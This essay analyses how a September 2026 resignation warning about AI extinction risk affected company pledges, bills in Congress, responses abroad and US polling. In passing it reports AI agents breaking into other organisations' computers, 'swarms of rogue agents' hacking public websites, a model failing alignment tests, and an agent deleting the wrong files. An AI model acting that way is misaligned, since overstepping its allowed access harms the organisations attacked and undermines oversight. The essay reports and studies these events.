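The warnings of September 2026 are easier to study than the pause letter of spring 2023. That letter came out eight days after GPT-4, so nobody could separate the effects of the letter from those of the model. The 2026 warnings have a clear start date, 8 September, and pollsters had already asked some of the same questions in earlier years. But other events could also have contributed to any changes that followed. Companies had disclosed over the summer that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and a national election was eight weeks away.

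### The first week

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic and warns of extinction |
| 9–10 September | Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say in public that they share his fear |
| 11 September | Sam Altman tells Fortune that OpenAI favours a coordinated slowdown |
| By 13 September | Dario Amodei publishes an essay that also calls for one |
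| 14 September | President Trump calls the danger a hoax |
| 15 September | News breaks that two senators want a vote on their bill to test advanced AI |

Coxon, who was 27, made his announcement in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September, Pacific time. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly, and that both were racing to build a self-improving superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces one of the posts, in which he said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was not a "marketing stunt", and that senior staff tended to soften their language for the press.

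Kahn calls Coxon a safety researcher, but Coxon says he spent three years on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He had therefore helped build the systems he warned about. Critics questioned how much he could know about Anthropic. Tenbarge (*I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, 2026) cites a report that he had worked there for only about six weeks, while Solender (*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026) gives four months and adds that he gave up his shares in the company when he left.

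A company can usually dismiss a former employee's complaint, but people who still worked at Anthropic supported this one. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His colleague Samuel Marks said it could happen in the next few years. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the company's alignment lead put the chance of extinction this decade at more than 10%, and that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

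By 13 September the thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. A view on X means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for several. One post in Coxon's thread had 24.1 million views and 119,000 likes when Zeteo reproduced it, or about one like for every 200 views. These numbers show how widely the message spread, but are weak evidence of how many people it convinced. Television and newspapers then carried it to people who never use X. By the middle of the month nearly all American adults had probably heard some version of the warning, which left researchers with no unexposed group for comparison.

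Trump replied on Truth Social on 14 September. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and listed it with the investigations and impeachments he had faced. He promised that AI and data centres would do more for the economy than oil or the internet. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes another passage, in which he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

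### What the companies promised

Altman spoke before Amodei's essay appeared, so he was not responding to it. Kahn reports that in his interview on 11 September, Altman said OpenAI favoured slowing down together with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceX, Meta and perhaps others. He hinted that talks had begun and that the companies might announce something soon. He also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, partly because of safety concerns about its latest models and partly, he hinted, because the business wasn't ready.

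Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown or pause among the leading developers in democratic countries, and some kind of international agreement. He also made a promise that Anthropic could keep by itself, to invite independent evaluators to work permanently at its offices and review its safety work. His preferred choice was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

The joint slowdown faced a legal obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Amodei therefore said that some kinds of coordination would need a government exemption. Soon afterwards the president called the danger a hoax, so an exemption looked unlikely. A company can still slow down alone, as the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, pointed out: "If they want to slow it down, they should." But a company that does so may lose customers to its rivals, which Amodei and Altman wanted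 to avoid by coordinating.

No coordinated slowdown appears to have followed. However, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests. This costly decision came less than three weeks after Coxon's post, but the failed tests explain it well enough. The post may only have made it riskier to release the model anyway. OpenAI released a successor in November, and on 18 November Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's resident evaluators had started work by early December.

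PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites analysts and former government evaluators who thought the two companies were using their promises to seek public favour and try to set the terms of their own safety rules. Amodei's offer fits that description in one respect, because Anthropic would choose who inspected it. But evaluators with permanent desks would probably see problems that visitors miss, and no law required Anthropic to let them in.

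Share prices can't show how investors reacted to the warnings, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded. Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI had put off its own sale.

### Old bills in Congress

In January a review of public statements found about 20 members of Congress who took AGI seriously. By 11 September, Solender reported, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action on AI. The two counts measure different things, because a member can want action on AI without expecting AGI, but dozens is still a lot of members to speak up in three days. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress.

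Most of the laws they wanted were already on paper:

| Proposal | What it would do | Position before 8 September |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Make the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Introduced in 2025 |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Introduced |
| Trahan–Obernolte bill (the Frontier Act) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, and override state laws on AI development for three years | Introduced |
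| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Promote innovation and accountability; text not yet public | Built on a bill from the previous Congress |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Sanders had announced a ban on 3 September |
| Kennedy bill | Require a kill switch that companies control | Unclear |
| Select committee | Give AI a bipartisan committee of its own | Senator Ruben Gallego proposed it after the post |

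The sponsors of the first five had begun work before Coxon's post, so the claim that the post produced them fails a hoop test. The post may still have changed their chances. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, and Ted Lieu began promoting his bill again. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) credits the warnings with reviving such bills and counts the new Innovators Caucus as part of the response. A Democrat and a Republican in the House founded the caucus to represent small AI businesses, though they also want it to start work on federal rules.

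The Frontier Act could undo part of what earlier warnings achieved. It would require developers to disclose whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", much as California already does, but its three-year override would probably suspend state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Some safety campaigners and Democrats dislike the bill for this reason. Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, says it should "just be the start". Any estimate of how much the bill would add to regulation has to subtract the state rules it would replace.

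Some supporters of the select committee did not believe the warning. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The same member backed the committee because it would save committee staff from learning about AI themselves. Some others objected that it would compete with existing committees. If the House creates it, the vote will be poor evidence that members fear extinction.

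When the post appeared, the House had only a few working days to act on any of this before a six-week recess that would end after the election. Johnson called fears of AI wiping out humanity overstated and said a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. The Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, was unsure whether his own bill would gain support. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch on 15 September, a week after the post.

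Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass his kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. But he said in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that passing a wider AI bill would certainly be impossible before the election, and probably in the session after it.

Kennedy seems to have been right so far. Congress does not appear to have passed any law on catastrophic risk by early December. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, describes Democrats as turning to the prevention of such harms. This fits what many of them said in September, when they described AI as a job for 2027 if they won a majority. Even a majority might not be enough, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and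 the president can veto them.

### Responses abroad

Britain took 12 weeks to respond. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September.

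Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which was also Coxon's main complaint. This overlap is only weak evidence that the September warnings influenced him, because British governments had wanted to lead on AI safety since the Bletchley summit, Burnham's office had set up its AI Taskforce in August, and the G20 presidency would have needed a theme anyway. The warnings probably made human control a more attractive theme than, say, productivity. The Manchester Compact, if countries agree to it, would be a set of principles rather than binding law.

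The issue also reached the United Nations, where Altman addressed the Security Council in late September. Kahn reported that China's top spy had warned that AI could endanger the Communist Party. A government that fears losing power through AI may want some of the same controls as people who fear extinction, but nothing suggests that a resignation in San Francisco prompted the warning. Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to hinder AI.

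### Polls that repeat an earlier question

Alarming poll figures appeared within days. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) on 16 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day and apparently about the same poll, reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. People who see a moderate risk may not be very afraid. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

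Back in April 2023, YouGov had found only 46% concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. It is tempting to line up 46%, 63% and 73% and see a surge. But it is easier to agree that something "could potentially threaten" survival than to say you are concerned that it "will cause" the end of humanity, so part of the increase may come from the wording. Only repeated questions can show a change:

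| Question | Earlier | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: liberals concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) | +19 |
| YouGov: conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) | −1 |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more good than harm in daily life | 34% (March 2026) | 34% (September 2026) | 0 |

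The YouGov figures, from *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, show a large rise among liberals, but over more than three years. It is unclear whether the latest interviews took place before or after 8 September, so some, perhaps all, of the increase could have happened before Coxon wrote anything.

The 2023 baseline of 46% may be higher than the normal level for that year, because both polls that produced it took place while the pause letter was still in the news. YouGov first asked the question in early April 2023, less than three weeks after the letter, and just after a question that described the letter and its signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". When critics objected, YouGov repeated the poll on 7–11 April. This time it asked about extinction before it mentioned a pause, listed AI among nine possible causes and let people say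 that AI could not end humanity. The result was 46% again, so the order of the questions made little difference.

Quinnipiac University's polls give a better test of the September wave because they are only six months apart. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults on 19–23 March and published the results a week later. It published its second poll, which refers to the recent warnings, on 30 September. If it took as long to publish the second poll, it did the interviews well after Coxon's post. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was two points lower than in March. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so if the September sample was similar in size, the margin on the difference is about 4.7 points (3.3 × √2). The true change was therefore probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three.

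The same series shows how an interrupted time series can mislead when it has too few points. The share had risen from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, about one point a month. If that trend had continued, it would have reached about 61% by late September. An analyst who compared 61% with the actual 53% would conclude that the warnings had made Americans eight points less worried about AI. It is much more likely that the earlier rise had levelled off.

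Asking about daily life may also be the wrong way to detect fear of extinction, because somebody can find a chatbot useful every morning and still believe it may kill everyone in ten years. Even in September, when warnings about uncontrolled machines filled the news, 52% of Americans in Quinnipiac's poll were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

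Support for regulation has little room to rise. In September, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Support was already high before the warnings, with YouGov (2026) finding 75% in favour of more AI regulation and only 4% in favour of less in a poll that ended on 2 April. In mid-September, most respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. The answers were similar in April 2023, when 57% to 61% supported a six-month pause, depending on how YouGov phrased the question.

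None of these polls measured how important AI is to voters compared with other issues. In The Argument's poll from early summer, 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. A rise in that figure would be better evidence that politicians had something to fear, but no poll appears to have repeated the question since the post.

### The gap between the parties

In 2023 conservatives were three percentage points more likely than liberals to worry that AI would end humanity, but by 2026 liberals were 17 points more likely to worry about this. Other polls find a similar gap between the parties. In a YouGov poll for The Economist on 18–21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

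The gap between Democrats and Republicans existed six months before Trump's post on 14 September, so the post can't have created it, even though many voters take cues from their party's leader. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, a gap of 21 points, compared with 24 in the Economist poll. The questions differ, so the three extra points mean little. Another YouGov survey, from early in 2026, asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI, and found 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned. That smaller gap may mean that Democrats distrust AI in particular, or it may just reflect the vaguer question.

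Conservatives are a poor comparison group for estimating the warnings' effect on liberals from the YouGov figures, because they heard the warnings too, and many also heard their leaders reject them. Concern rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by one point among conservatives, so a difference-in-differences estimate would put the effect at 20 points. If the warnings had frightened both groups equally and Republican leaders had then reassured conservatives, that estimate would wrongly include the effect of the reassurance.

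The gap more likely opened because attitudes to AI became tied to attitudes to the Trump administration, which opposed AI regulation and promoted data centres. The timing fits, since the gap appeared between April 2023 and early 2026. But the polls can't rule out other causes, such as job worries rising faster among Democrats.

Politicians are less neatly divided. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator about to retire, disputed the word "hoax", though he wanted the industry to write the first rules itself. Hawley kept pushing for government tests. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, appeared with Bernie Sanders at an event called the Pro-Human AI Assembly on 15 September. Nathaniel Moran, Lieu's Republican partner on the kill-switch bill, called for prudent policy and said "we need AI to flourish". Such alliances help with a Senate vote, but will be harder to keep together if Republican voters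 see fear of AI as a Democratic cause.

### Causes that came before the post

Incidents with AI agents are the most important rival cause. In their letter to congressional leaders, Hawley and Blumenthal gave these incidents as their reason for acting, writing that swarms of rogue agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do. Before Coxon resigned, Greg Casar's office had already asked for hearings because of the hacking.

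The incidents don't explain the timing as well. OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face break-in in July, but dozens of members of Congress spoke up only in the second week of September. The summer recess probably explains part of the delay, since members are in Washington less in August and reporters ask them fewer questions. The post is still the best explanation for why so many spoke within three days, but it explains less of what they proposed, since most of the bills already existed.

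Those bills were available because campaigners, staff and legislators had worked on them for years. The organisers of the assembly had probably also planned it before 8 September, since a programme with Bannon, Sanders and Trahan takes time to arrange. If Coxon had posted the same words in 2022, a member of Congress who wanted to act would have had no bill to support. This work, some of it funded by donors who had heard earlier warnings, is a slower effect of public talk of AI risk that comparing August with September would miss.

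The election both encouraged and hindered a political response to the warnings. According to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), the industry's donors were already spending heavily on the election by March, and data centres had become one of the most fiercely contested AI issues of the campaign. Candidates therefore already had reasons to talk about AI, and Democrats could use the warnings against Republican leaders. But the election also kept members of Congress away from the Capitol for six weeks when attention was at its highest.

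Kahn thinks the approaching share offerings also played a role. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so business reporters had good reason to cover a researcher who accused it of recklessness. Tenbarge suspects that billionaires are running a campaign to profit from the panic. The older argument that warnings of danger help sell AI has some force here, but a company that wanted a high share price would be taking an odd risk by agreeing that its product might kill people.

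People's own experience with AI is another possible cause, and an old poll gives a rough idea of how large its effect could be. In April 2023, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The share of people who told Quinnipiac that they had never used AI fell from 33% in April 2025 to 27% in March 2026. If that 6% had all become frequent users, with the same level of concern as that group, the national figure would have risen by about 1.6 points (6% of the 26-point gap).

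Even this is probably too high, because frequent users tend to be young, and in 2023 people under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned, regardless of what they used. Using agents may have a different effect. Someone who has watched a program delete the wrong files may find loss of control easier to imagine than someone who has only asked a chatbot for recipes, but no poll from 2023 could measure that.

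### Why better-known people had less effect

Geoffrey Hinton has a Nobel prize and Altman runs OpenAI, yet no warning from either got this much attention. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argues that the message was not new and that people were finally scared enough to believe it. That fits Kahn's explanation that the audience had changed more than the messenger.

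Another reason might be that Coxon gave up shares in a company about to go public, which made it harder to accuse him of talking up their value. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had also been willing to lose his shares so that he could criticise the company, and the response was smaller. Giving up money may have helped, but it was evidently not enough by itself.

The support from serving staff seems more important. In 2024 a sceptic could treat Leike's resignation as a quarrel with one employer about its priorities. In 2026 staff at three companies publicly agreed with Coxon within two days, and the head of the company he had left then agreed too. Each statement also gave journalists a new story, whereas a famous person repeating a familiar opinion gives them much less to write about. The extinction statement of 2023 had more eminent supporters, but most of their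 names came out together, as a single story.

One case is not enough to test these explanations properly. Compared with Leike's resignation, Coxon's came with more capable models, recent hacking incidents, an election, a share offering and vocal colleagues. Any of these might have made the difference, and some may have mattered only in combination. A second resignation with the same support but no recent incidents would help show whether the incidents mattered.

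Coxon's post also did not say what anyone should do, as Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, and experiments suggest that a good message needs to. Those experiments also found extinction a poor theme for mobilising people, so going by them, the thread should have been weak campaigning. Perhaps a news event works differently from a paragraph in a survey, since it also changes what friends, reporters and politicians talk about. Or perhaps the experiments were right, and people read the thread, worried for a while and did nothing.

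### Nearly three months later

By 5 December the effects easiest to confirm were statements: members of Congress had made demands, two chief executives had endorsed a slowdown, and Burnham had proposed principles. Action was rarer, and although OpenAI had held back one model, it did so for its own reasons. California's law was already in force, and a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it with its Astra models on 14 September, but the law came from an earlier wave of warnings. Training programmes won't have application figures that could show an effect until 2027.

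Three months is too short to judge the warnings' effect on legislation. Two years passed between Scott Wiener's first outline of SB 1047 and Newsom's signature on SB 53, and the new Congress doesn't meet until January. But the companies' promise to announce a slowdown "soon" can be judged by now, and they have done little to keep it.

Public fear may fade before legislators are ready to act. After the warnings of 2023, the share of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race fell from 46% that April to 36% in a survey with the same wording in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. By June 2025 it had risen to 43% in YouGov's poll, without any open letter as famous as those of 2023. If concern follows the same course, perhaps a fifth of those who were worried in September 2026 will have stopped worrying by the spring of 2028.
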